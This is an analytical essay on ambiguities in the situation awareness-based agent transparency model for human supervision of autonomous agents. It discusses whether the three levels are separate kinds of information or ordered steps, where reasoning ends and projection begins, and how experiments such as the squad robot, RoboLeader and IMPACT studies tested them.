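# Conceptual ambiguities in the three levels of agent transparency

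## What the three levels are and where they came from

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is a scheme for deciding what a machine should show the person who supervises it. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set it out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, at a time when military planners wanted one person to supervise several unmanned vehicles. The model sorts the information into three levels: what the machine is doing, why it is doing it, and what it predicts will happen. Researchers have since applied the model well outside the army. *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Chen, 2021) lists several applications, including an assistive robot for older adults and a fake news detector.

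### Agents, operators and trust

In this literature, an agent is software or a robot that plans and acts towards goals with some independence from the human who works with it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) counts a computer program as an agent if it can detect its environment through some input and affect it through some output. By this definition, a program that proposes routes is an agent, and so is a robot that drives them. The operator is the human who supervises the agent or decides whether to accept its proposals. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) points out that the operator usually keeps the final authority in military systems. But an operator with that authority may still lack good grounds for accepting or refusing a proposal.

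Suppose a route planner recommends leaving the main road and gives no reason. An operator who has seen the planner get it right all morning may agree even if the recommendation rests on an out-of-date report. Another operator, who remembers a string of false alarms, may reject a sound recommendation. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in 1997 work on which the 2014 report relies, called the first mistake misuse and the second disuse. Over-trust leads to misuse, and under-trust to disuse. Wright and colleagues add that inexperience, a heavy workload and a consistently reliable system all encourage over-trust. This makes a good agent more dangerous in one respect than a mediocre one, because its operator gets out of the habit of checking.

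An operator who can see the agent's reasons can check them. If the planner's message mentions fog and the operator knows that the fog has lifted, the operator has good reason to refuse. Chen and colleagues expected transparency to work this way, by bringing trust into line with the agent's actual reliability (they call this calibrated trust) and so improving decisions about when to use the agent. They did not expect it to make people trust agents more. A display that shows that an agent is unreliable should lower the operator's trust.

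### From Endsley's awareness levels to the SAT levels

The "situation awareness" in the model's name comes from a 1995 theory by the human-factors engineer Mica Endsley, who divided a person's knowledge of a changing situation into three awareness levels: perception, comprehension and projection. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains them with the example of a military pilot. Perception is noticing three enemy aircraft and their positions and speeds. Comprehension is combining these facts to work out what aircraft flying that close together, in that place, are probably there to do. Projection is judging how likely they are to attack. Each awareness level depends on the ones below it, since a pilot who never noticed the aircraft cannot forecast what they will do.

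Endsley's levels describe a person's awareness of a situation, while the SAT levels describe information that an interface supplies. Chen and colleagues took Endsley's idea of identifying what a person needs to know about a situation and applied it more narrowly, to the agent's task, its logic and the outcomes it predicts. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues later specified that SAT Level 1 supports perception, Level 2 comprehension and Level 3 projection. As a result, "projection" can mean either a forecast that the agent computes or a forecast that the operator makes, perhaps using the agent's forecast or disagreeing with it.

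A robot that carries water and ammunition for an infantry squad might propose reaching the rally point by a wooded track instead of the shorter way across a field. The table below shows what its display might include at each level under the 2014 definitions. The first column gives the questions Chen used in 2021 to sum up the levels.

| Level | 2014 definition | Items the 2014 report lists for the display | The supply robot |
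|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: what is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? | Current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Current goal; intent, planning process and progress; current performance; status | Its position and battery charge; the rally point; a dashed line along the wooded track |
| Level 2: why is the agent doing it? | The reasoning behind the actions; the constraints and affordances that the agent considers in planning | Resource limits; constraints and affordances; feasibility; risk; trade-offs between alternatives; history of past performance | The field offers no cover and its rough ground could overheat the motors; the track is longer but sheltered |
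| Level 3: what should the operator expect to happen? | Projected future state; predicted consequences; likelihood of success or failure; uncertainty about these projections | Expected outcomes; probability of success with a confidence interval; reliability; likelihood of error; history of past performance | Arrival in 40 minutes with a quarter of the battery left; nine chances in ten of success; a delay of ten minutes if the track is wet |

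An affordance here is a feature of the surroundings that helps the agent, such as a clear line of sight for its cameras. The lists are meant to guide designers, and much of the 2014 report is about how to show their contents graphically. For Level 2, it uses a design by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner the vehicle can reach the target, and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. An operator can then see, without reading an explanation, why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle.

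Chen and colleagues expected the operator's workload to rise with the amount of information. They thought Level 3 could offset part of the increase, because an agent that calculates a plan's chance of success saves the operator from doing so. They also accepted that an operator short of time might do without one of the levels.

The model also draws on two other bodies of work. One is John Lee's account of what trust in automation depends on, which he reduced to purpose, process and performance. For an unmanned vehicle on patrol, the purpose might be to detect threats along a route. The process is how its algorithm does this, for instance whether it only monitors an area or also identifies threats within a certain distance. Performance includes any tendency to fail on certain terrain. Lee proposed that an interface should show all three, with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm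 the operator. The SAT model names all three in its list for Level 1 rather than assigning one to each level, and the 2014 report's worked example of a squad robot also fits all three into Level 1.

The other source is the beliefs-desires-intentions framework, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995 to describe rational agents. Beliefs are the information an agent has about the world, desires are the goals it might pursue, and intentions are the goals to which it has committed itself. The agent updates its beliefs, selects a goal, carries out a plan, and then repeats the cycle. The supply robot believes that the field is exposed, has the goals of reaching the squad and keeping its motors cool, and has committed itself to the track. The framework gives the SAT model an account of what is inside an agent for a display to report. Desires and intentions fit naturally under Level 1, while beliefs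 supply much of the material for the reasons at Level 2.

### What the agent computes, what the display shows, what the operator knows

Wright and colleagues observe that researchers disagree about whether transparency is something the automation provides or something the operator understands. Definitions in the SAT literature show the same disagreement. Chen and colleagues define transparency as a "descriptive quality of an interface", its ability to let an operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning process. Bhaskara, in a review that presents their model at length, defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. An interface can therefore be transparent under Chen's definition even when the operator isn't looking at it, but not under Bhaskara's. Chen's definition suits the SAT levels better because the levels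 list information to display. It leaves open whether an operator who sees that information will understand it.

Somebody has to select which parts of an agent's computation the display shows. A robot's planner may take into account its surroundings, its remaining resources, the results of its past actions and the condition of its human teammates, while the screen may show a single icon for whichever consideration counted most. The icon can be accurate and still leave out nearly everything that went into the choice. It could also be inaccurate, if the designer has misjudged which consideration was decisive.

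Operators may interpret a correct display in different ways. The 2014 report gives an example from research on probability. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, whereas a rise in the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1 looks like a fivefold improvement, though the two are the same change. A designer could correctly display the agent's figure in either form, and two operators could still come away with quite different ideas of how much safer the new plan is. A claim that some information belongs at a given level is therefore a claim about the display, and evidence about what operators learned does not directly settle it.

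### The test settings and the measures

Most of the experiments that bear on the levels use one of three simulated settings.

The Autonomous Squad Member is a robot mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and moves by itself towards a rally point. In the main experiment of *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), participants kept track of the robot through its display while watching a virtual landscape for threats.

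RoboLeader advises an operator guiding a convoy of three vehicles, one crewed and two uncrewed, through a simulated town. It recommends route changes, which the operator accepts or refuses. Wright and colleagues varied whether its message gave no reason, a reason such as dense fog, or both the reason and the age of the report it was based on.

IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies) is a planner for many unmanned vehicles of different kinds. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) describes a laboratory version in which a simulated agent recommended two plans for each mission, ranked first and second, and college students chose between them.

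Bhaskara reports that the agent in that IMPACT study sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but that the supporting information on its display was always accurate. The study is therefore evidence of how people use accurate explanations from an agent that makes mistakes, but not of how they would fare with an agent whose display misrepresents its reasoning, which is the first of the two gaps just described.

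When an operator accepts or refuses an agent's proposals, experimenters can mark each decision right or wrong. Proper use is accepting a proposal that is right, and correct rejection, which the 2014 report also calls "proper disuse", is refusing one that is wrong. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, accepting a wrong proposal is misuse and refusing a right one is disuse. Chen and colleagues add a case in which the operator notices that the agent is wrong and overrides it, but the operator's correction is also wrong. An experiment needs to measure both proper use and correct rejection, because a participant who accepts every proposal will have a perfect record of proper use and no correct rejections.

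Participants in the Autonomous Squad Member experiment had no proposals to accept or refuse, so the researchers measured situation awareness instead. They used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the experimenter pauses the simulation, asks the operator questions and compares the answers with what is actually happening in it. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and the outcomes it projected. The researchers treated these as tests of perception, comprehension and projection respectively. A participant could do well on all of them without being any better at judging when to overrule a robot. Researchers in all three settings have also collected ratings of trust and workload, and in some studies they timed the decisions.

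Three disputes arise from these definitions and experiments. The first is where Level 2 reasoning ends and Level 3 projection begins, when a forecast of danger can be the reason for a plan. The second is whether uncertainty belongs to Level 3, where the 2014 definition puts it, or to every level, since a robot can be as unsure of its present position as of its arrival time. The third is whether the results of experiments that add Level 2 information to Level 1, and then Level 3 information to both, reflect the kind of information on the display or only the amount.

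## Three ways of reading the levels

The definition of a level affects all three disputes. If the levels are steps, a display that shows Level 3 information should also show Levels 1 and 2, and an experiment that adds the levels in order tests the model as it stands. If they are separate kinds of information, a designer can choose among them, and the same experiment leaves out displays that the model allows. The model's developers hold that the levels are separate kinds. Many people who use the model describe them as steps, usually without saying why. Reviewers of the research complain that the levels are too loosely specified for anyone to test much about them.

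### Separate kinds of information

Chen and colleagues borrowed three levels from Endsley but not the claim that each one depends on those below it. They wrote that transparency may not be cumulative, and that an interface may not need all three levels, because "they are simply different aspects". Their example is an operator under time pressure, who may need only the agent's proposed action (Level 1) and the projected outcome (Level 3) to make a good enough decision. A squad running out of ammunition could accept the supply robot's plan once it knows that the robot will take the wooded track and arrive in 40 minutes, without first learning why the robot is avoiding the field.

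Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues strengthen the claim in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, where they contrast the hierarchical phases of situation awareness with the "three independent levels" of the SAT model. But in the same sentence they describe each level as information that the agent "needs to convey", which sounds less permissive than the example of the hurried operator. Later in the paper they call the levels "interrelated".

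By then they had revised the model into the Dynamic SAT model, in which loops connect the agent's goals and actions with its reasoning and projections. They illustrate it with an autonomous vehicle that has two places to reach, a tree and a sign. Once the vehicle plans to go to the tree, it forecasts reaching the tree but not the sign. It then reasons only about what helps or hinders that trip, and if it meets an obstruction, its forecast changes again. The loops also run backwards, since a vehicle that doesn't achieve a projected outcome has to plan again.

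The levels can be both "independent" and "interrelated" without contradiction. The loops connect stages in the agent's decision-making, while independence can be a claim about the parts of a display. A car's speed affects its arrival time, but a dashboard can show one without the other. This reading is inferred from the paper, not stated in it. It preserves the independence claim but narrows it to mean that a designer can leave out a level, not that an operator can manage without it.

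The authors also make the practical argument that the levels have helped people design displays. For the squad robot, Chen and colleagues recommended going through the levels one at a time to supply the right amount of information at the right moment. The resulting display has a small panel of icons for the robot's plan, its main motive and the outcome it projects. The IMPACT researchers conveyed the same kinds of information through text, vehicle icons on a map and a pie chart. In a follow-up study, Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to an area below the map, with text and a sliding scale. The RoboLeader researchers varied only the reasoning in the agent's messages, which they classed as Level 2. The designers of these quite different machines and screens could start from the same three questions.

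A checklist can be useful even if its items overlap or depend on one another, so its usefulness is weak evidence that they are independent. The squad robot and IMPACT experiments do not test independence either, because every display that showed a higher level also showed the lower ones. No participant had to make a decision with a forecast but no reasons.

### Steps on a ladder

The ladder reading appears mostly in retellings of the model. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a review, describes the agent's current goal and state as information for the "entry phase", its reasoning as the second stage and its projections as the third. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) sets the SAT model beside a scale from low to very high transparency, on which information about predicted outcomes counts as "high". On such a scale, a display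 that includes more of the upper levels counts as more transparent.

The SAT levels are numbered one to three, after Endsley's awareness levels. Readers who know that Endsley's levels are cumulative will naturally assume that the SAT levels are too.

Experimental practice also encourages this reading. In most of the SAT experiments, each higher transparency condition keeps everything in the lower one and adds more. The conditions have names such as "SAT 1", "SAT 1+2" and "SAT 1+2+3". To compare five studies that each named their conditions differently, Bhaskara sorted all the conditions into low, medium, high and very high transparency, and explained that the level rises with the amount of information. The model's developers write in the same way. Chen and colleagues observe that increasing the level of transparency requires more information on the interface, and Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues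 report that operators in the first IMPACT study performed best at the "highest level of transparency", meaning the display with all three SAT levels.

The ladder has more than habit in its favor, because Levels 2 and 3 both seem to need Level 1, at least when the forecast is about the agent's own plan. If the supply robot's display showed only "nine chances in ten of success", the forecast would be of little use, because the operator wouldn't know what the robot was trying to do. Similarly, "the field offers no cover" explains nothing to someone who doesn't know that the robot has decided to avoid the field.

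It is harder to show that Level 3 depends on Level 2. An operator who sees the wooded track on a map, with an arrival time of 40 minutes, understands the forecast but can't judge whether to believe it. A defender of the ladder can point to Chen and colleagues' discussion of Level 3, which cites a robot that could answer questions about its projections and concludes that users need to know the basis for a forecast as well as the forecast itself. But the basis for a forecast may differ from the reasons for the plan. The field's lack of cover helps explain the route, but to check the 40 minutes the operator needs to know how fast the robot moves on wet ground.

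The dependence argument therefore supports only a partial ordering, in which Levels 2 and 3 each build on Level 1 but neither clearly needs the other. The Dynamic SAT model fits this ordering reasonably well, because one of its loops runs directly from goals and actions to projections, although another passes through reasoning.

The squad robot experiment is also some evidence against the ladder. Bhaskara reports that participants who saw the robot's reasons did not answer questions about its reasoning significantly better than participants who saw only Level 1 information. Participants answered better when the display also showed projected outcomes than when it showed the reasons alone. If each SAT level supplied the matching awareness level, comprehension should have risen when Level 2 information was added. This is one experiment with a small effect, and a particular icon may have been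 hard to read. Still, it suggests that people use a forecast to work out the reasons for a plan, as well as using the reasons to work out a forecast.

A scheme can also be a ladder by design. A workshop paper in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) builds its own scheme on Endsley's theory. It starts with the agent's bare decision, then adds the facts the agent perceived, then the inferences it drew directly from those facts. The order is part of the definition because nobody can follow an inference from facts they haven't seen. The paper describes a procedure that gives every user this information in the same fixed steps, so that no operator misses something that might change the decision. The expected drawback is that some users would find it redundant or slow. The paper also describes an alternative in which users ask for the information they want.

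The levels can form a ladder without higher ones being better. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) treats the transparency level as a setting that designers should match to the user and the task. People doing a very familiar task can often tell what an agent will do from its visible actions, so a display that stops at Level 1 may be all they need.

### What the reviewers object to

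The reviewers care more about whether a designer or an experimenter can tell what belongs on each level than about whether the levels are steps. Bhaskara found that the "high transparency" condition contained different things in different studies. It added predicted outcomes in the squad robot experiment, the agent's uncertainty in the first IMPACT study, and the age of the report behind a recommendation in the RoboLeader study, which is further reasoning rather than a projection. So a rise in trust in one study's high condition could not easily be compared with the results of the next.

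Different information also seemed to help with different decisions. When the IMPACT agent was right, participants who saw its reasons accepted its proposal 87 per cent of the time, and adding uncertainty information raised this only to 89 per cent. When the agent was wrong, adding the uncertainty information raised correct rejections from 67 to 81 per cent. A designer who knows only that the third condition is "more transparent" would not know that the added information helped almost entirely with catching errors. Bhaskara concluded that researchers should work out which information helps an operator and in what context, and should measure the operator's understanding directly. Bhaskara also noted that the suggestion about Levels 1 and 3 "has not been tested", as of 2017.

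None of this is an objection to dividing information into state, reasons and outcomes. Bhaskara called the SAT model a good starting point and did not propose merging or dropping a level.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, are more hostile. Writing about control rooms in nuclear power plants, they repeat four criticisms from an earlier report for the Halden Reactor Project, a nuclear research programme: the model's conceptual foundations are weak, its content and structure are ambiguous, its claims are overstated, and the early experiments do not validate it convincingly. The 2020 report develops the last criticism in a way that also gives some support to the charge of ambiguity.

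Skraaning and colleagues separate verification, which is checking whether the displays express the model consistently, from validation, which is checking whether the model's predictions come true. On verification, they found that some displays present information from one level at a different level, or at more than one, and that displays from the laboratory that developed the model differ from each other. They add that Bhaskara's 2020 review with Skinner and Loft had independently noted such inconsistencies. The definitions make these inconsistencies hard to avoid, because Chen and colleagues list the history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. On validation, Skraaning and colleagues considered the evidence for better performance and trust stronger than the rest, but still unreliable, and they wanted experiments to include a baseline control condition.

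Of the two problems, verification is the more serious for what the levels mean. If two teams put the same fact on different levels, a failed prediction might mean that the model is wrong or that one of the teams misapplied it, and nobody could tell which. The levels could still be the right categories, though. Skraaning and colleagues call the model the most ambitious formulation of the idea that operators should see into automation, and more precise definitions might resolve much of their complaint.

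One of their own examples, which they use for another purpose, shows how imprecise a level can be. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled against a system whose actions they could not see. Boeing had at one stage considered a light to warn that the software had failed, but not one to show that it was acting. Both lights would show the automation's current status, which is Level 1 information. A designer who set out to "provide Level 1" could install either, and could not tell from the model which one the pilots needed.

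Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing operators everything would overload them, so they do not recommend it. They object partly to the word "transparency" itself, because engineers in other fields use it for technology that works so smoothly that the user doesn't notice it. They would prefer "apparency" for a display that reveals the automation's workings. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) found benefits from transparency in component-level automation, but a third experiment failed to reproduce them with automation that took over the execution of procedures. This gave them a further reason for caution. The result concerns the type of automation, not the SAT levels, but it bears on who benefits from seeing what.

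Other reviewers leave the levels unchanged. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, compare four models by their guidance on what to disclose, how and when, so that researchers can choose one to suit their application. The SAT levels mainly address what to disclose. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) objects that the original model covers only what the operator needs to know about the agent, and not what the agent needs to know about the operator. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* similarly argues that a robot may seem limited to users if it communicates only its own information and nothing about how they are performing. Neither criticism requires changing the three levels.

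The model's developers had already conceded the point about two-way communication. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wrote that the original model might not be enough for complex military settings, and their Dynamic SAT model lets the human's goals, reasoning and projections inform the agent as well. But the journal accepted their paper in April 2017, six months before Bhaskara's first review came out, so it cannot be a reply to any of the reviewers. Chen and her colleagues do not seem to have answered the charge of inconsistent displays directly. They do agree with the reviewers on the need for experiments in several domains, which the 2014 report had already called for to find out whether the effects of transparency depend on context.

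### Can the levels be both separate and ordered?

Different kinds of information can still have an order. The reason for a route, for example, makes no sense without the route. The authors' claim conflicts with the ladder reading only over whether a designer may leave out a middle level. If an operator cannot understand Level 3 without Level 2, then Levels 1 and 3 can't be sufficient, even when the operator is in a hurry. Accepting the 2014 example therefore means rejecting the strict ladder.

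If the levels are treated as a scale on which higher means more transparent, it is unclear where to place a display that shows Levels 1 and 3. If a display's transparency is the highest level it shows, this one ranks equal to the full display, although it gives no reasons. If a display ranks only as high as it gets without a gap, this one ranks equal to Level 1 alone, and the forecast adds nothing to its rank. If transparency is the number of levels shown, this one ranks equal to a display with Levels 1 and 2, but that number measures only the amount of information and ignores its kind.

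A weaker rule does work. One display is more transparent than another if it shows everything the other shows and more. By this rule, the full display is more transparent than either two-level display, and each of those is more transparent than Level 1 alone. The rule gives only a partial order, because it can't rank the display with Levels 1 and 2 against the one with Levels 1 and 3. This argument is an inference from the definitions, not an objection from the reviews, but it explains how the same researchers can call the levels independent and also report results at "higher" transparency. In a cumulative design, every condition contains the one before, so the rule ranks them all. "Level" in those reports means an experimental condition, while in the model it means a kind of information. The two uses are easy to confuse because the third condition is usually the one that adds Level 3.

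### A display with Levels 1 and 3 only

The three readings lead to different predictions about the display that nobody had tested by 2017. Suppose the supply robot shows its wooded track, arrival in 40 minutes and a 90% chance of success, but not its reason for avoiding the field. The operator has a few seconds to accept or refuse.

On the authors' reading, she should decide about as well as she would with all three levels, and better than with Level 1 alone. She would do badly on SAGAT queries about the robot's reasoning, but her decision wouldn't depend on knowing it. If she had more time, the missing reasons might matter. If the levels form a strict ladder, the forecast should be of little use to her, since she has nothing to support it. She should do no better than with Level 1 alone, and worse than with Levels 1 and 2.

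The reviewers make no single prediction, but their demand for context implies that the result will depend on what is wrong with the plan. If the squad needs its ammunition within 20 minutes, a forecast of 40 minutes exposes the problem and the operator can refuse. If the robot is avoiding the field because of an old report of enemy fire, the forecast may be accurate even though the plan is poor, and the operator would need to see the robot's reason to spot the mistake. Averaging the two cases in an experiment could show a moderate benefit from Level 3 and hide that the operator had caught every mistake of the first kind and none of the second.

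The positions part, then, on three points:

- **Whether an operator can do without the reasons.** The authors think she sometimes can. The strict ladder rules it out, and the reviewers want to know for which decisions.
- **What "more transparent" means.** On the ladder it means a higher level. The authors can consistently use it only for a display that adds to another, and the reviewers doubt that a ranking is much use to a designer who doesn't know what each display contains.
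- **What an experiment should vary.** A believer in the ladder can add the levels in order. The authors' claim of independence calls for leaving levels out as well, and the reviewers' objections call for varying particular items of information, such as an arrival time or the age of a report, with different operators and tasks.

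## Where reasoning ends and projected outcomes begin

To leave a level out of a display or add one in an experiment, designers and researchers need to know which information belongs to it. The line between reasoning at Level 2 and projections at Level 3 is unclear when the agent's reason for a plan is the outcome it expects. Several of the 2014 examples of reasoning are forecasts.

### Forecasts among the reasons

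The history of past performance, which Chen and colleagues list at both levels, is the most obvious overlap but probably the least serious, because the same record can serve different purposes. An agent may send another vehicle because of a record of late arrivals, which makes the record a reason. An operator may use the same record to decide how far to trust the next predicted arrival time, which is presumably why it also appears beside reliability and likelihood of error in the Level 3 list. A designer could show the record in both places without contradicting either definition.

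The treatment of time is harder to defend. At Level 2, the size of a vehicle's icon shows how soon the vehicle can reach the target. At Level 3, a timeline in the proposed IMPACT display shows how long each vehicle will take to complete the plan. Suppose a drone needs six minutes to reach a boat and four more to search it. The six-minute travel time is Level 2 information and the ten-minute total is Level 3, although the planner had to forecast the travel time to forecast the total.

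Fuel raises the same problem. For Level 2, Chen and colleagues describe a grid of small squares representing total fuel capacity. Coloured squares show how much each plan will use, grey ones show the reserve, and a red line marks the point at which standing orders require refuelling. When the agent considers a new plan, the grid shows the fuel it would need, and any of those squares that fall below the line change colour. The report calls them "projected fuel blocks". The warning that the squad robot may overheat on rough ground is also at Level 2, though it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. The robot's Level 3 display, however, includes its rates of resource use and what they imply for the rest of the mission.

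Risk appears at all three levels. It is on the Level 2 list, and one of the illustrations for Level 3 is a map shaded by degree of risk. In the IMPACT example, Chen and colleagues recommend the same kind of map for showing threats at Level 1, citing the same review of how to communicate medical risk. They don't explain how risk differs from level to level. There may be a sound distinction, since a known enemy position is a present fact and the chance of an ambush is a forecast, but a shaded map could show either.

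These comparisons are between passages of the report and do not come from a published critic, but they help explain the inconsistent displays that Skraaning and colleagues found.

Two of the model's developers later moved some of the forecasts between levels in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019). The paper mentions performance history only in its Level 3 heading and illustrates that level with a battery display for supervisors of drone swarms. A yellow line means that a drone can reach its next waypoint but won't have the energy to get home, and a red line means that it can't reach the waypoint. On the later IMPACT screen the paper describes, a vehicle's time from its goal is Level 3 information, while the size of its icon, which shows only its speed, stays at Level 2.

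This is tidier than the 2014 scheme, but the overlap remains in their example of Level 2, a phone's navigation app that reports a slowdown and suggests a faster route. Calling that route faster is a forecast, and without it the slowdown, though a present fact, would be no reason to turn off the road.

### Why an agent's reasons contain forecasts

Careless sorting explains only part of the overlap. An agent that picks the plan with the best expected result has to predict the results before it can choose, so its projections are inputs to its reasoning. Suppose an agent has to send a convoy by one of two routes. It predicts how many minutes each will take and the probability of an ambush, and it picks the route with the lower cost according to this formula:

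cost = minutes + weight × probability of ambush

The weight expresses how much importance the agent should give to an ambush compared with a delay. The table shows the result for two weights.

| Route | Minutes | Ambush risk | Cost with a weight of 200 | Cost with a weight of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10% | 60 | 55 |
| B | 55 | 2% | 59 | 58 |

Route B wins narrowly with a weight of 200, but route A wins if the weight is 150. The routes tie at 187.5, where route B's lower risk, by eight percentage points, offsets its 15 extra minutes.

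The weight belongs only to Level 2, because it reflects the agent's priorities and does not predict what will happen on either road. At a weight of 200, the agent will accept two extra minutes for each percentage point of risk it avoids, and at 150 it will accept a minute and a half.

An operator who approves route B should expect the convoy to take 55 minutes and face a 2% chance of ambush. These figures are Level 3 information by the 2014 definition, but they are also part of the agent's reason for choosing route B. So are the figures for route A, which describe a journey that nobody will make if she approves route B.

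She could also disagree with the agent. She may know that the squad is almost out of ammunition, so time matters more than the agent's weight implies. Or she may know that a patrol has just cleared most of route A, and put the risk there at 5% instead of 10%. Route A's total would then fall to 50, making it clearly the better route. Seeing the weight would help her notice that the agent gives too little importance to time, and seeing the forecasts would help her notice that it overestimates the danger. Most people would call either one a mistake in the agent's reasoning.

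Trade-offs between alternatives, another item on the Level 2 list, combine weights and forecasts in the same way. Cha and colleagues illustrate them with a set of experimental interfaces for planning a robot's path. One lets the user set weights with sliders for "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely", which always add up to 100. Another shows a predicted result by comparing a path the user draws with the best and worst possible paths for whichever of the three the user cares about. The slider settings alone can't show a trade-off, because they don't show how much stealth the user would lose by choosing a faster path.

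### Can the operator's question decide the level?

A defender of the three levels can reply that a projection can serve as a premise when the agent compares plans or as a forecast about the plan it has chosen. An operator who asks why the agent prefers route B to route A is asking a Level 2 question and needs the projected figures as premises. If she asks when the convoy will arrive, she is asking a Level 3 question and needs one of the same figures as a forecast. The levels would then sort the questions that operators use a display to answer, and operators could use the same figure at both levels without undermining the distinction.

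Chen and colleagues do not make this argument, but it fits the purposes they give for some of their displays. They want the icons to explain the agent's choice of vehicle, and the timeline to let the operator judge whether the chosen plan meets the mission's needs. If the level depends on the purpose, the drone's six minutes and its ten minutes can belong to different levels.

The fuel grid is harder to classify. According to Chen and colleagues, it helps an operator understand why the agent chose certain vehicles and assess how the suggested plan will affect the fuel supply. The first use belongs to Level 2 and the second to Level 3, but the same squares serve both, so the grid's purpose doesn't determine its level.

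The reply also assumes that somebody has already chosen a plan. In the IMPACT experiments the participant chooses, and she can still pick the plan the agent ranked second. That plan's predicted travel time helps explain the ranking, but it is also the travel time she should expect if she overrules the agent. A designer therefore can't assign all the forecasts for the chosen plan to Level 3 and all the forecasts for the alternative to Level 2.

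This may not matter much to designers, who can go through the questions in turn and, if one figure is the answer to two of them, show it once. It matters more to experimenters, because they use the levels to define their conditions. They can control whether "55 minutes" appears on the screen, but not whether a participant uses it to check the agent's choice or to work out when the convoy will arrive. This may help explain the odd result from the squad robot experiment, in which participants answered questions about the robot's reasoning better once the display also showed projected outcomes.

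Some agents can reason without forecasts. For example, a robot that follows the rule "in daylight, never cross open ground" detects that it is noon and that the field is open, so it takes the wooded track. Its complete reason is the rule and those two present facts. The people who wrote the rule presumably expected that a robot in an open field would come under fire, but the robot has not calculated that risk, and a display that gave the risk as its reason would misdescribe how it decided. The robot can work out its arrival time after choosing the track, or not at all, so the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is sharp in this case.

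A later version of the Autonomous Squad Member gave some reasons of this kind. Cha and colleagues describe a display that shows the observations behind the robot's behaviour, such as the squad lying down or a loud noise. In some scenarios, the soldiers dropped to the ground to crawl under an obstacle, and the robot mistook this for a response to incoming fire. An operator who saw the robot's explanation could recognise the mistake without a forecast.

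Rules can refer to the future too. The red line on the fuel grid represents a rule about refuelling, but to apply it to a new plan the agent has to predict how much fuel the plan will use. Even a rule-following agent's reasons are free of forecasts only if its rules refer only to the present and past. The distinction between reasons and projections is therefore real, but whether it gives two separate sets of information depends on how the agent decides. It does not for planners like the one in IMPACT, which compare plans by what they are likely to achieve.

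### Plans and predictions

Level 1 and Level 3 are also easy to confuse because a plan, like a projected outcome, is about the future. For example, a dashed line on a map shows where the robot will go if nothing stops it. Chen and colleagues place this line at Level 1, with the agent's goals and intentions, and reserve Level 3 for the plan's expected outcomes.

The underlying difference is between what the agent intends and what it predicts. A robot can follow its planned track exactly and still arrive 20 minutes later than it predicted. The operator can refuse or change the plan, but she can only decide whether to believe the prediction.

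Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the robot plans to turn back if a stream is too deep, and calculates a one-in-three chance that it will be. Turning back is then both a planned action and a predicted event. An agent that keeps replanning may have no settled intentions about the end of its journey, so it can only predict what it will decide when it gets there. When an IMPACT vehicle loses contact with the operator, Chen and colleagues want the display to show where it will go in the meantime and where it will head once contact returns. These are plans, but Chen and colleagues put them under Level 2.

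Later descriptions make it easier to read Level 3 as what the agent will do next. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) still put action plans at Level 1, but they describe Level 3 as information about the future state "of the agent". A robot's future state includes where it will be and what it will be doing. The 2014 definition referred to the agent's projection of the future state, which could also be the state of a road or an enemy.

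Hildebrandt (2026) goes further in *Governing the Transition to Action*, a paper about AI systems that support people in safety-critical work such as air traffic control. In a one-sentence summary of the SAT model, he assigns an autonomous system's perception to Level 1, its reasoning to Level 2, and its "projections and planned actions" to Level 3.

Hildebrandt doesn't argue for this arrangement, and he may not have intended a change. The order is natural for someone thinking about how an agent works, since the agent perceives, reasons and then acts. The 2014 levels instead begin with what the agent proposes to do, and include what it has perceived mainly as a reason for the proposal. A report of fog on the road would be a reason at Level 2 in the original model, but could count as a perception at Level 1 in Hildebrandt's summary. His version therefore changes what belongs in the bottom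 level as well as the top one.

The air traffic system he proposes keeps predictions and actions apart. One component predicts the paths of aircraft and flags two that are converging, before anyone proposes a response. A separate component decides how to respond, for instance by informing the controller or by recommending an action with some urgency. If the system predicts a conflict in four minutes and recommends that one aircraft descend, the controller may accept the prediction and reject the descent. If a study grouped both as "Level 3 information", researchers couldn't tell which of them had influenced her.

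### How the IMPACT researchers divided the screen

The second IMPACT experiment required separating reasons from forecasts on a working display. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2016) reported on the interface and how people performed with it. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) is a later journal article on the same kind of task.

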